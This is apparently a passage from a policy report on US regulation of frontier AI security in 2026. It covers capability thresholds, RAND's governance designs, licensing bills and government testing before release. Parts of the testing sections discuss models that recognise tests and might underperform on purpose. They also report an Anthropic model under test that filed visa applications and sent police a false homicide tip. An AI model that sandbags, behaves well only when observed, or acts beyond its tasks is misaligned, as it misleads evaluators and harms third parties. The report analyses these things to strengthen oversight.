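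The results also arrive late, because a developer can submit a model only after much of the training is done, when the weights are already worth stealing. A process built around release dates might never examine a model that its developer does not plan to release, such as the one mainly behind the Hugging Face break-in. Officials could ask for tests at intervals during training, but Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that a model's abilities are hardest to determine then.

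Scores near a threshold are uncertain even when everyone is honest. Mythos Preview completed one of the British institute's simulated attacks in six of ten attempts. With so few attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 88%. If the legal threshold were 50%, that result would not show whether the model was above or below it. More attempts would narrow the range but take more time and computing power.

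A model may also notice that it is being tested. When the institute replayed its July incident, newer Claude models remarked more often that they were being tested. The replay examined the models' behavior rather than their hacking ability, so it doesn't show that any model has hidden its ability from the federal benchmark. But a model that connected a high score with restrictions would have a reason to do badly on purpose, and its developer would have a similar reason not to investigate its abilities thoroughly. Ball and Ramakrishnan think that a law triggered by dangerous properties would discourage companies from investigating and disclosing them, while the public depends on companies for most of what it knows about them.

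Secrecy makes these problems harder to correct. Keeping the test questions secret makes sense, because a developer could train on them and an attacker could learn from them. There is less reason to hide the threshold. An agency can announce that a model qualifies if it completes certain kinds of attack at a certain rate, and still conceal the simulated networks it uses for testing. If the threshold is secret, a developer cannot plan for a designation or show that officials applied the standard wrongly. The order says only that the government will share assessments with developers "as appropriate".

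Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that when the White House finished the voluntary framework, it would not disclose who had seen it or when companies would use it. Hale (2026) reported in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* that a September lawsuit challenged federal agencies over the secrecy. In mid-October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covered.

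The government began making decisions about particular models before the framework existed. On June 26, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group at the government's request, and by July 8 the administration had cleared a broad launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls this de facto licensing. The think tank often criticizes the administration, but the dates alone show that OpenAI had no finished federal standard to compare its model with.

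The standard could gain legal force without an act of Congress. The law firm McDermott warns in *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* that the voluntary framework might become a standard of care, the level of caution that courts expect from a reasonable company. A developer could then be sued for ignoring a standard that isn't public.

### What scaling with capability would require

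For security requirements to rise with capability, someone has to measure capability repeatedly, including before a company starts using a model internally. The rules also need several capability thresholds that trigger different duties, and officials must be able to adjust those thresholds as models and attackers change. No current federal proposal does all of this.

| | What triggers coverage | Do duties rise with capability? | Who can extend coverage to cheaper models? |
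|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Compute, then revenue and spending | Mainly through thresholds that developers set for themselves | Congress |
| Executive Order 14409 | Classified test of hacking ability | One threshold, followed by voluntary access | The NSA's director, for models developers submit |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample rule | $1 billion in yearly AI research spending | Left to the rest of the law | Legislators, by lowering the amount |
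| Companies' own frameworks | Developers' tests against their thresholds | Yes | Each company, for its own models |

The FRONTIER Act's tiers depend on money, so a very large developer that trained a model a hundred times as capable as its last one would stay in the same tier. Each framework must identify the thresholds at which a capability could pose a catastrophic risk, and the Commerce Department must set minimum requirements for frameworks and review them every year. Officials could use that power to demand stronger protection at each threshold, but the bill doesn't oblige them to.

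As introduced, the bill lets the responsible Commerce official raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds for its tiers but not lower them. The official must review the thresholds at least every two years and publish the reasons for each decision. At the current pace, models' time horizons grow about a hundredfold in two years.

The restriction conflicts with the bill's own criteria. Officials must choose the thresholds that best capture the models and developers that pose catastrophic risk, and must take better algorithms into account. Better algorithms let developers train dangerous models with less compute, which is a reason to lower the compute threshold. But officials couldn't lower it, even to reverse an increase that turned out to be a mistake.

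The restriction has a reasonable motive. It assures small developers that an ambitious regulator will not gradually extend the law to them, and it leaves any expansion to elected legislators. But Congress is slow, and the restriction also protects small companies whose models are dangerous. LawAI, a legal research institute, has emphasized the value of a capable body regularly updating which models a policy covers. A compromise would let officials lower the threshold only after publishing test results that show a specific danger below it, and the change would expire unless Congress confirmed it.

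### A cheap, dangerous model from a small firm

Imagine a firm with 30 employees that trains a model with 100 billion active parameters on 30 trillion tokens. By the formula, this takes 1.8 × 10^25 operations, less than a fifth of the threshold. The firm then uses reinforcement learning to make the model exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It has spent $80 million in total.

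The FRONTIER Act would impose no duties on this firm, so the firm would not have to tell the Commerce Department if a foreign government stole the model's weights. Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending rule would not cover the firm either. The NSA's benchmark might identify the model as dangerous, but only if the firm volunteered it for testing.

It is less clear whether the bill covers a firm that starts from someone else's open-weight model, if that model took more than 10^26 operations to train. The bill counts the original run together with modifications that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". A court could read this to mean that the firm inherits the whole count and becomes a frontier developer after a few days of cheap fine-tuning. That reading would cover a firm that built a dangerous model this way, but also every business that fine-tuned the same open-weight model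 to answer customers' emails. On a narrower reading, the firm counts only the operations it ran itself and has no obligations under the bill.

Testing would distinguish the hacking model from the email assistant. Officials can already download and test open-weight models without anyone's permission, as CAISI has done with GLM-5.2. For a private model, they would need legal authority to demand access when they had evidence that it was dangerous, regardless of how much compute was used to train it. The firm might then have to meet requirements that address the model's danger, such as protecting the weights and reporting a theft. It would make less sense to impose the registration and governance audits that Congress designed for companies with thousands of employees. Protecting the weights might still cost more than the firm could afford, but that wouldn't make the model less dangerous.

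### A harmless model from a giant

A very large developer might use 2 × 10^26 operations to train a general-purpose model for translation and customer service, and tests might show that it is worse at hacking and biology than models anyone can already download. The FRONTIER Act would still cover the model, because the developer's framework must apply to each of its frontier models, but the NSA would have no reason to designate it.

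The extra cost to the company would probably be modest, since it already has a framework, an auditor and a security team for its stronger models. But officials could spend weeks on this model's report while a more dangerous model's report waits. Both would benefit from a quick process in which the developer submits test results and officials can reduce the duties for that model while keeping the company-wide duties in place.

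The bill provides no exemption for a single model. Officials could raise the compute threshold to 3 × 10^26, with at least 180 days' notice, but that would also exempt every other model between the old threshold and the new one, however dangerous.

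## Binding security standards, inspections and licences

After Congress decides which developers to cover, it must decide what to require of them, how officials will check compliance, and what happens to companies that fall short. Regulators have already faced these questions with nuclear reactors, chemical plants and medical records. In the RAND report *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) drew on that experience to design four ways of securing AI developers, ranging from compulsory federal standards to voluntary cooperation.

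### How RAND studied existing security rules

The team compared American security programs that apply to private organizations. It counted seven but listed eight: nuclear plants, chemical plants, the electric grid, health records, payment cards, cloud services for federal agencies, and two programs for government contractors. In early 2025, it also interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity. Few worked at AI companies at the time, and some federal experts were reluctant to talk during the change of administration.

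The team had too little public data on how well the regulated organizations resist attacks to say which program gives the best security. Its report is therefore better evidence on how to make companies comply than on whether compliance keeps spies out.

Mitch and colleagues concluded that a program needs clear requirements, a way to verify compliance, a means of enforcement, and an organization with enough authority, staff and expertise to run it. Where one of these was weak, companies complied less and left more gaps in their security.

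Requirements come in two main kinds. Prescriptive rules specify what a company must install, such as a fence. Outcome-based rules specify what it must achieve, such as keeping intruders away from dangerous chemicals, so a university laboratory on an open campus could lock one building instead of fencing the grounds. Prescriptive rules are easier to enforce, but a company can follow them all and still be easy to rob. Outcome-based rules adapt better to new attacks, but an official has to judge whether each company's plan is good enough.

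### Health records, chemical plants and the power grid

Many organizations ignored the federal rules on health records even though the rules had the force of law. The rules cover more than a million healthcare providers, insurers and related businesses. In the early years, the Department of Health and Human Services relied mainly on these organizations to assess themselves. When it began auditing a sample, it found widespread violations, and many organizations lacked basic safeguards for electronic records. The number of investigators fell by 30% between 2010 and 2023. At one point there were only 60, or about one for every 17,000 organizations.

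The Defense Department let contractors vouch for their own cybersecurity until audits in 2019 found failings as basic as missing multifactor login. Many contractors now have to pass an outside assessment.

An AI regulator would have few companies to watch, perhaps five to ten at the frontier. Hiring people who understand both AI systems and state espionage would be harder. The June 2026 draft of the House bill would have let CAISI pay critical technical experts above the usual government limits, Cybersecurity Dive reported. The draft would also have directed the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, to examine how well developers protect their model weights.

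The program for chemical plants came closest to success among RAND's cases, but it did not last. The rules covered only plants that held enough of a dangerous chemical. These plants had to meet 18 outcome-based standards, and inspectors helped them write security plans suited to their sites. Plants also had to check employees against the federal terrorist watchlist. The checks identified at least ten people with suspected links to terrorism who had sought access to chemical facilities, which is a concrete result even if nobody knows what those people intended.

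But a 2020 federal review found that officials had not updated the program's cybersecurity guidance in more than a decade. In 2023 Congress let the program's legal authority expire, so inspectors can no longer enforce its rules. An AI security law would be more vulnerable to both failures. Its guidance could go out of date within months, and if the law had an expiry date, renewal would depend on a Congress that has so far struggled to pass anything on frontier AI.

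After a blackout in 1965 cut power to more than 30 million people, the electric industry set up a body to write voluntary reliability standards. Some companies did not fully follow them, and the body itself asked for legal backing. Congress gave it the power to penalize violators in 2005, two years after an even larger blackout. But legal force did not guarantee good standards. A 2019 federal review found that the industry's cybersecurity rules still left out some recognized best practices.

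### The strictest design, step by step

RAND's strictest design would need an act of Congress. It would turn CAISI into a regulator within the Commerce Department, under a five-member board that the president appoints and the Senate confirms.

A company preparing to train a model with 3 × 10^26 operations would first register the model and submit a self-assessment stating the expected training compute, the type of model and where the computing power comes from. The regulator would use the compute figure to place the company in a risk tier. In RAND's example, the high-risk tier starts at 10^26 operations, the medium tier starts at 10^23, and everything smaller is low risk.

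The company falls in the top tier, as it should, but the lower boundary looks far too low for 2026. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, took about 3 × 10^23 operations to train. A law with these tiers would require yearly audits of companies whose models took no more computing power than GPT-3. Even companies in the lowest tier would have to register and certify that they met basic standards, a burden that matters most for small firms.

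The company then looks for weaknesses in its software, buildings, staffing and suppliers, and writes a security plan. The plan must include a fixed list of baseline controls, roughly equivalent to SL3 on RAND's five-step scale. It must also show how the company will achieve broader outcomes, such as preventing a foreign intelligence service from copying or altering the weights. The regulator reviews the plan and decides whether to approve it.

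Even this design aims only for about SL3 to SL4. If the December 2026 reports are right that OpenAI and Anthropic are at or just below SL3, that is still more than the industry has, and both companies might fail the baseline on the day the law took effect.

The regulator would also have trouble writing the baseline. Mitch and colleagues compared the 126 measures in RAND's SL2 through SL4 with five existing sets of security standards and found several measures that no formal standard covered. The gaps included monitoring how staff and software interact with the weights, simulated attempts to steal them, and the four independent layers of security that SL4 requires. If Congress required four independent layers, inspectors would still need to know what counts as independent. Federal work on an SL3 standard, which began in 2026, may fill some of these gaps.

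After approval, inspectors visit the company to check whether it does what it promised. They examine buildings and access controls, interview engineers, security staff and executives, and watch routine procedures. With this access, they could settle disputes like the one in December over Anthropic's security level.

Government hackers then try to break in. Teams from the NSA or CISA can use classified knowledge of how Chinese and Russian services operate, and can keep trying for longer than most private testers. One CISA team spent eight months on a single federal agency, while a typical commercial test lasts two or three. If ten developers each needed an eight-month test every year, the government would need about seven full-time teams. But CISA's testing staff shrank in early 2025. Developers may also resist, because a government team inside the network could see trade secrets or find problems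 that lead to more regulation. Mitch and colleagues suggest starting with joint exercises in which the company's defenders watch the attack as it happens.

The company must report serious incidents to the regulator within 72 hours. It must also send a quarterly security report that includes failed intrusions and how quickly staff noticed them. Employees can report violations confidentially, and the law protects them from retaliation.

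A company that fails an inspection would first get a plan for correcting the problems, with perhaps 30 days to fix critical failures and 90 to fix moderate ones. RAND's sample fines start at $100,000 for late or incomplete paperwork. A systemic failure would cost at least $10 million, plus $5 million for each day it continued. To protect small companies, RAND suggests capping total fines at, for example, 2% of annual revenue.

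For a company with $5 billion in revenue, the cap would be $100 million. The daily fines would reach it in 18 days, after which further delay would add nothing to the total. The cap might also be too low to change the company's behavior. In the earlier invented example, the developer saved about $200 million a year, net of its own extra losses from theft, by spending less on security than society would want. Even if the developer were sure to be fined, a 2% fine would exceed that saving only if its revenue were above $10 billion. The stronger threat is the regulator's power to suspend training or release until the company fixes the problem, since a month's delay can cost a frontier developer far more than the fine. The regulator could also name the company publicly.

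### Federal contracts, industry certification and cooperation

The government could instead make security a condition of selling AI to federal agencies. The White House budget office and procurement officials could do this without a new law by extending FedRAMP, the program that approves cloud services for government use. An accredited outside assessor would test the developer's security, and officials would grant an authorization that lasts for a period such as two years and that they could suspend or revoke.

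Government agencies can already use models from OpenAI and Anthropic through approved cloud services, but that approval does not require the developers to apply the full set of government controls to the systems where they build the models. RAND's proposal would cover those systems too, with stricter requirements for more sensitive work. A model that handled ordinary personnel data would need a level between SL1 and SL3, one used for law enforcement or critical infrastructure would need SL4, and one that analyzed secret intelligence would need SL5.

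On paper, this top tier is stricter than anything in the compulsory design. But a developer could avoid it by turning down secret work, and a company with no federal customers would have no obligations. FedRAMP has also had trouble keeping up with demand. When approvals took too long, some agencies used unapproved cloud services.

AI companies could also set up a consortium to write standards, send in outside auditors and publish a list of certified members. Companies would know which measures work and could update the rules quickly. Membership would be voluntary, though, so demanding rules might drive away the companies that most needed them. Mitch and colleagues note that the industry-led programs for payment cards and the electric grid ultimately relied on powers backed by government, which an AI consortium would lack.

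The lightest option is cooperation without common rules. Federal agencies could share intelligence about attackers, offer penetration tests and help vet employees. Full security clearances are available only to American citizens, so RAND also suggests a narrower check for links to foreign intelligence services. This check might extend to foreign staff but would need new legal authority.

Mitch and colleagues rate the four approaches as follows.

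| Approach | Security achieved | Likelihood of compliance | Success in limiting the burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory federal standards | High | High | Low |
| Authorization for federal use | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | Medium-low | Medium-low | High |
| Voluntary collaboration | Low | Low | High |

These ratings are expert judgements about programs that do not exist. The "high" scores for compulsory standards are based on the assumption that the regulator has the staff to enforce them, and the health records program shows how much this matters. An underfunded agency with broad powers might achieve less than a well-run procurement program.

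RAND's advice depends on how much harm policymakers expect from frontier AI. Mitch and colleagues think compulsory standards may be justified if policymakers believe it could cause a catastrophe, and a lighter approach may be enough if they expect more moderate harm. People who cannot decide how serious the risk is, probably the majority, can combine approaches. The government could offer intelligence and penetration tests now and put security conditions into federal contracts while Congress debates a law. All of these would use the same technical standards, so work on the standards would be worthwhile even if Congress never made them compulsory.

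### Licensing

Under binding standards, a company can usually keep working until an official stops it. If it needs a licence, it cannot begin until an official agrees, so it has to wait when the evidence is unclear or the agency is slow.

Nobody may operate an American nuclear power reactor without a licence, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can change, suspend or revoke. A government could similarly license the release of an AI model, the training of a new one, or the data center used for training. Only a licence for training or for the data center could require adequate protection before the model's weights exist.

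The best-known scholarly treatment of the idea is *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Anderljung and colleagues. They argued that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, that developers struggle to prevent misuse after release, and that capabilities spread quickly to other people. They called for safety standards, registration and reporting, and a way to make companies comply, such as licensing or a supervisory agency that could punish violations. They also warned that badly designed rules could slow innovation or favor established companies.

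In December 2024, five senators led by the Republican Mitt Romney proposed something close to a licence for release. The U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), bill S.5616, would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department, with an authorized budget of $50 million. Before releasing a model above 10^26 operations, a developer would have had to test it for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks, using an evaluation designed by the office, and submit the results. The office would then have had up to 90 days to review the model and could have prohibited its release if the developer had not done enough to reduce those risks.

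A company could ask for a second review or appeal to the Commerce Secretary, and each could take another 90 days. Anyone who knowingly released a prohibited model faced up to ten years in prison, and other violations carried fines of up to $1 million a day.

The bill gave the office a veto rather than a licensing power. It banned the release of any model the office had prohibited, but did not itself require developers to wait for the review to finish, leaving such timelines to later regulations. Without a waiting period, a developer could have published an open-weight model during the review, and the office could not have recalled the copies by prohibiting the model later.

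The bill also would have required CISA, working with the NSA and NIST, to write or choose binding cybersecurity standards for developers to protect model weights from theft. However, it defined a covered model as one "accessible to users in the United States". A company could have argued that this excluded unreleased models, leaving their weights outside the rules during the months when they were most secret.

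The bill lapsed when that Congress ended, fifteen days after its introduction. Weaker versions of the idea have been proposed since. In September 2025, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), which would set up a testing program in the Energy Department. Developers above a compute threshold would have to submit their models before putting them on the market, and the department would draw up a plan for permanent federal oversight, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The U.S. Senate text sets a minimum fine of $1 million a day for breaking the rules, which was the maximum in the 2024 bill.

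Akin Gump's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* (2026) notes that the White House's June 2026 order rejects mandatory licensing. But Linklaters' *New U.S. AI executive order favors tech innovation while prioritizing security* warns developers that a president can revise or repeal such an order at any time.

Before the Senate talks on blocking unsafe models stalled, negotiators were also discussing a role for federal courts in enforcement (Rozen, 2026, *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*).

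The United States has no licensing law for frontier AI, but in the summer of 2026 the government decided when the public could use particular models from Anthropic and OpenAI. A company seeking a formal licence would at least have known what test it had to pass, when a decision was due and how to appeal. Even people who would rather the government did not have any such power therefore have a reason to want it set out in a statute.

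### Tying the security level to capability

None of these designs makes security requirements rise directly with capability. RAND's compulsory tiers depend on training compute. The 2024 Senate bill would have required the Commerce Secretary to recommend a new definition of covered models every two years, based on what models could do, but Congress would have had to change the law to adopt it.

RAND's plan for federal contracts comes closer because it already matches security levels to levels of risk. Legislators could keep that structure but base the risk level on the model's capability instead of the sensitivity of the government's data. For example, a developer might need SL3 for any frontier model, SL4 once a model could complete a realistic network attack without help, and SL5 once a model could do most AI research work. The exact thresholds would need far more work, but developers would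 know years ahead what security each one required.

The law would need a warning threshold below each of these, to leave time for the upgrade. The earlier formula for when preparation must start, H / 2^(L/d), used the dangerous horizon H, the preparation time L and the doubling time d. If officials test models only every m months, that gap counts as lost time too, so the warning threshold can be no higher than

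H / 2^((m + L)/d)

The warning has to come at about 18% of the dangerous horizon if tests run every three months, an upgrade takes six months and the doubling time stays at its current 3.6 months. Monthly tests would raise that to 26%. Neither warning leaves time to build a new facility, so the law would have to require that work earlier. The formula also assumes steady progress, but a company may release a new model that passes both thresholds at once.

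Some developer will eventually cross a capability threshold without the required security in place. An order to stop training would prevent the model from becoming more capable, but it wouldn't protect the existing weights. The company would first have to find every copy, delete the unnecessary ones and move the rest to offline storage. The company could then use the model only after it reached the required security level, or under temporary limits that inspectors had approved, such as a small number of staff working through an interface that blocks copying. If the government owned a high-security facility, as Nevo has proposed, it could host the model in the meantime. A 30-day correction plan could cover the storage and the limits on access, but building an SL4 data center would take longer.

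A binding rule would change the incentives that led Anthropic to weaken its own commitments. A company that failed to prepare would have to pause, while a rival that had built its secure facility early could continue. Security spending would then bring a competitive advantage, at least over other American companies, though foreign developers could carry on regardless.

Unprepared companies might avoid tests that could trigger the rule, so the law could require tests on a fixed schedule and punish them more heavily for hiding that they crossed a threshold than for reporting it. Government testers and protected whistleblowers would make hiding it riskier.

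If all the leading developers were unprepared at the same time, officials would have to halt the American frontier AI industry or excuse everyone. They would probably excuse everyone, and companies that expected this would have little reason to prepare. A law that required SL4 today would create that situation. A more credible law would set a realistic deadline for each level and require inspections of companies' progress before it. Any waivers would be temporary, come with published reasons, and require strict storage of the weights.

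## Government testing before release

A law that ties security levels to capability would depend on reliable tests. Federal officials already test some models before release, but only when a developer agrees, and no law requires a company to wait for the results.

### What a test involves

Testers first need access to the model. At a minimum, the developer gives them an account much like a customer's some weeks before release. Serious testing also requires a version without the usual refusals and filters, a view of the model's written reasoning, and enough computing power to let it work on a problem for hours. The fullest access is a copy of the weights, which lets testers retrain the model themselves but also creates another copy that could be stolen.

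The testers then measure dangerous abilities. For hacking, they put the model in a simulated network and count how many steps of an attack it completes. For biology, they ask it questions that come up in laboratory work, or compare how well novices perform a harmless procedure with and without its help. They leave the filters off to learn what the model could do for someone who had bypassed them, for example by stealing the weights.

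Next, testers turn the filters back on and test the safeguards. Specialists try to trick the model into helping with forbidden requests, and record how long this takes and whether one trick works on many requests. A dangerous model with strong safeguards may be fit to sell, although its weights would still need protection.

Finally, the testers write a report, and the developer currently decides what to do about it. It can add safeguards, limit who gets the model, delay the release or release the model anyway. A mandatory system could give an official the power to block the release, or only the power to require testing.

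### CAISI's agreements with developers

CAISI runs the older of the two federal testing arrangements. Its parent agency, NIST, first made agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to their major new models before and after release. Those agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests or include every frontier developer, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress. Three more companies have since signed, so fewer frontier developers are now left out.

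The lack of transparency matters more now. CAISI has no power to stop a release, so its influence depends on whether developers act on its findings. Without published results, outsiders can't tell whether a test ever changed a company's plans.

### The June order and its 30-day window

On May 21, 2026, President Trump was due to sign the earlier draft of the June order, which reportedly had a 90-day review window. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, he rejected the draft hours before the signing, reportedly after David Sacks, his former AI adviser, raised concerns. Executive Order 14409, which he signed on June 2, allows up to 30 days for review.

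The order gives the work to the Treasury, the NSA and CISA, and does not mention CAISI. The Commerce Department has only a consulting role, through NIST. The government therefore has two voluntary testing systems, one run by a civilian agency and the other led by an intelligence agency.

Under the Federal Register text, a developer may ask whether a model still under development qualifies. The government's 30-day period ends before "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, get the model. These partners receive it before the public so that they can find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. The whole process is voluntary, and the order expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance.

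Thirty days is enough for some tests. The British institute, AISI, published its results on Mythos Preview's hacking ability within about a week of the model's announcement. But a laboratory trial with novices can take longer than thirty days, so the order's narrow focus on hacking at least suits its timetable.

Joining also carries risks for developers. The law firm Ropes & Gray advises them to examine the terms that protect their trade secrets before they join, and notes that early access could give the chosen partners an advantage over competitors. It also expects some foreign developers to hesitate to give an unreleased model to an American intelligence agency. The Congressional Research Service adds that a federal collection of sensitive details about models could attract attackers.

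The agencies had until Saturday, August 1, to build the system. On Monday, a White House official said the details of the tests were final. Rozen wrote that the official did not immediately explain what the tests would measure or how the government would report the results. The White House had invited Anthropic to a Tuesday meeting about the tests, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed them there the week before.

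By the deadline, the government had finished designing the framework and was talking to the companies it was meant for. It is less clear whether the government had a working test, because nobody has published a list of models that went through the new process. OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which the government held back in June and cleared in July, came before the framework was finished. CAISI's examination of the open-weight GLM-5.2 did not depend on the order.

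### The Super Intelligence Force

In the autumn the administration added a pledge and a task force. On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. Microsoft, which has an agreement with CAISI, did not sign.

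Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on October 4, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are FTC chair Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon undersecretary Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office.

Five days later the force made its first demand, that all AI companies immediately disclose incidents involving their models and repair any harm. "This notification and remediation process is not optional," it said in a statement. The force was responding to incidents involving Anthropic's models. Anthropic had told the government that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's public website, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them, and nobody had broken into its systems.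 An Anthropic model had also sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*).

The demand has little legal force of its own. The full statement cites no statute, and Curi and colleagues found that it did not make clear how the government would enforce the demand or what the penalties would be. The statement refers to the administration's memorandum of understanding with the leading developers, but *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Trump has described the memorandum only as "morally binding". A press statement cannot create a duty that Congress has not enacted. A company that kept quiet might still break a state reporting law, or a federal law that applies to businesses in general.

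Ignoring the demand would still be unwise. Ferguson's agency can sue companies that deceive the public, and Michael helps run a department that buys a lot of technology. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) describes the demand as a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over AI companies.

The statement is too vague to work as a reporting rule because it does not define an incident or say how soon "immediately" is. Anthropic found its incidents in late September and told the force on October 9, and the statement does not make clear whether that was too slow. Michael is to build a reporting system that gives the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards). That system could supply the missing definitions.

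The task force adopted its charter on October 15. Stan reports that this started a 120-day period to settle how the government should handle AI. By that count, the period ends on February 12, 2027. The task force also agreed to commission a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". The members did not discuss new laws or rules, according to a White House account of the meeting. Clayton may instead let the industry set up its own body to write safety and security standards, according to Daws (2026) in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*.

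### What a compulsory test would change

Senators Hawley and Blumenthal want Congress to require testing. "Industry-led evaluations are not enough," they wrote in the September letter that Solender described. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up a program for testing models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The department is a sensible choice because its national laboratories already have classified facilities, very large computers and staff with security clearances.

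Developers would have to take part in the testing and, on request, hand over a model's code, training data, weights and details of its training, according to the bill tracker Congress Docket. Nobody could deploy a covered model in interstate or foreign commerce unless its developer had complied. This ban matters more than the fine, because the minimum fine of $1 million a day is about 1% of Anthropic's recent daily spending on computing and infrastructure.

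The ban depends on whether the developer cooperates, not on the test result. A developer that gave the department everything it asked for could apparently still release a model that did alarmingly well at designing pathogens. The department's main recourse would be its yearly advice to Congress on federal oversight. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025), a blog post, also finds that the bill gives the department no direct regulatory power, but calls it a de facto regulatory scheme because it penalizes withholding information.

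| | CAISI's agreements | Executive Order 14409 | Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | CAISI | Federal agencies, with the NSA's director deciding which models qualify | Energy Department |
| Models covered | Major new models from companies that agree | Models above a classified level of hacking ability | Models trained with more than 10^26 operations |
| Must developers take part? | No | No | Yes |
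| Can officials stop a release? | No | No | Only if the developer does not comply |

Access to the weights would give the department an advantage over CAISI. If testers suspect that a model's score understates its ability on a dangerous task, they can train it briefly on that task and see whether the score jumps. But a federal copy of the weights would need as much protection as the original. Even if a developer had spent billions to reach SL4, its model could be stolen from a government laboratory at SL2. Congress could reduce this risk by having the testers work at the developer's site.

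The U.S. Senate sent the bill to its Commerce Committee in September 2025, and the committee has not advanced it. The committee's senior Democrat, Maria Cantwell, proposed a separate AI framework in October 2026. Senator Mark Warner, also a Democrat, tried to move an AI safety bill around the start of that month, but a Republican objection blocked it, according to *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill* (Belmore, 2026).

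### Models in use before anyone tests them

A test before release would have come too late to prevent the Hugging Face break-in. It would also have come too late to prevent the visa applications, because Anthropic was still testing the model that submitted them.

Even a compulsory test could miss models that a developer uses only internally. Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, a developer could argue that use by its own staff is not deployment. The Energy Department could still demand information about an unreleased model if it knew the model existed.

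The simplest remedy is to require developers to tell the testers when they begin using a new model internally and to estimate its abilities. The testers would then choose which models to examine. A stricter rule would require a test before a developer ran many copies of the model with access to tools. Either rule would need to provide for retesting, because developers keep training their models and a result from March may not describe the version in use in June.

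### Rare failures and models that recognize a test

Suppose that a model does something destructive in one of every 1,000 long tasks, and that testers give it 300. The chance that they see nothing wrong is

0.999^300 ≈ 74%

If a model commits a destructive act once in every 1,000 tasks, a developer that gives it 20,000 tasks in a week should expect about 20 such acts. When a model completes n test runs without a failure, testers can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/n. AISI's July exercise had 122 runs across seven models, so even if every run had gone perfectly, the average failure rate could still have been as high as 2.5%. Testers can measure what a model is able to do much more easily than they can show that it almost never misbehaves, so monitoring has to continue after release.

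Tests understate how often a model misbehaves if it behaves better when it notices it is being tested. For example, a model that would misbehave in 5% of real tasks, but recognizes 80% of tests and behaves perfectly in those, would misbehave in only 1% of test runs. Testers could correct for this if they knew how many tests the model had recognized, but counting the runs in which it mentions being tested gives only a minimum, because a model may notice a test without mentioning it.

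Testers can make it harder for a model to recognize a test by copying tasks from ordinary use. They can also look for signs in the model's internal activity that it has recognized the test, though these methods are still immature. Testers need the developer's help with both, because the developer has the records of ordinary use and controls access to the model's internals. Realistic tests can also be dangerous, since the most convincing test environment is the real internet, where AISI's agents did their harm in July.

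### Benchmarks that wear out

Once nearly all models pass a benchmark, it can no longer separate a dangerous model from a very dangerous one. The formula for METR's time horizons gives a rough idea of how long models take to go from failing most of a benchmark's tasks to passing most of them. If the formula's slope, b, is 1, a model passes 20% of tasks of a given length when its horizon is a quarter of that length, and 80% when its horizon is four times that length. That is a sixteenfold increase, or four doublings, which takes a little over 14 months at the current pace.

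If officials need a year to write and approve a replacement test, they have to start when models pass only about 28% of the old one. The old test would still look hard then, and few budget officials would see the need for a new one.

Saturated tests still have some value. A model that fails an easy test of biological knowledge is probably not much help to a terrorist, even if passing proves little. Testers can also hold back harder tasks that no developer has seen, or choose measures without a top score, such as how many new software flaws a model finds in a week. Tests without a top score take longer to run, and experts have to check the results.

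### Money, staff and outside help

One policy institute recommends $84 million a year for CAISI, which now receives $10 million. If about 30 models a year needed testing, the larger budget would allow $2.8 million for each. The current budget would pay for 40 employees at $250,000 each, including overheads, and leave nothing for computing.

The NSA has far more staff, but they have many other duties. The June order provided no new money, and the Congressional Research Service found it unclear which organizations would do the technical work or with what resources. The Treasury, for example, had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse it was ordered to set up, where government and industry would coordinate fixes for software flaws. Better tests of hacking ability help defenders only if someone fixes the flaws that the models find. The Energy Department would have the same problem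 under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, which includes no new funding.

The government could add testing capacity quickly by using research centers that already work for it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) recommends centers such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which have secure buildings and technical staff and don't depend on money from AI developers. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. The proposal is also meant to correct a weakness in the order, which lets the NSA's director both set the standard and judge who meets it, so no outsider can catch a mistake.

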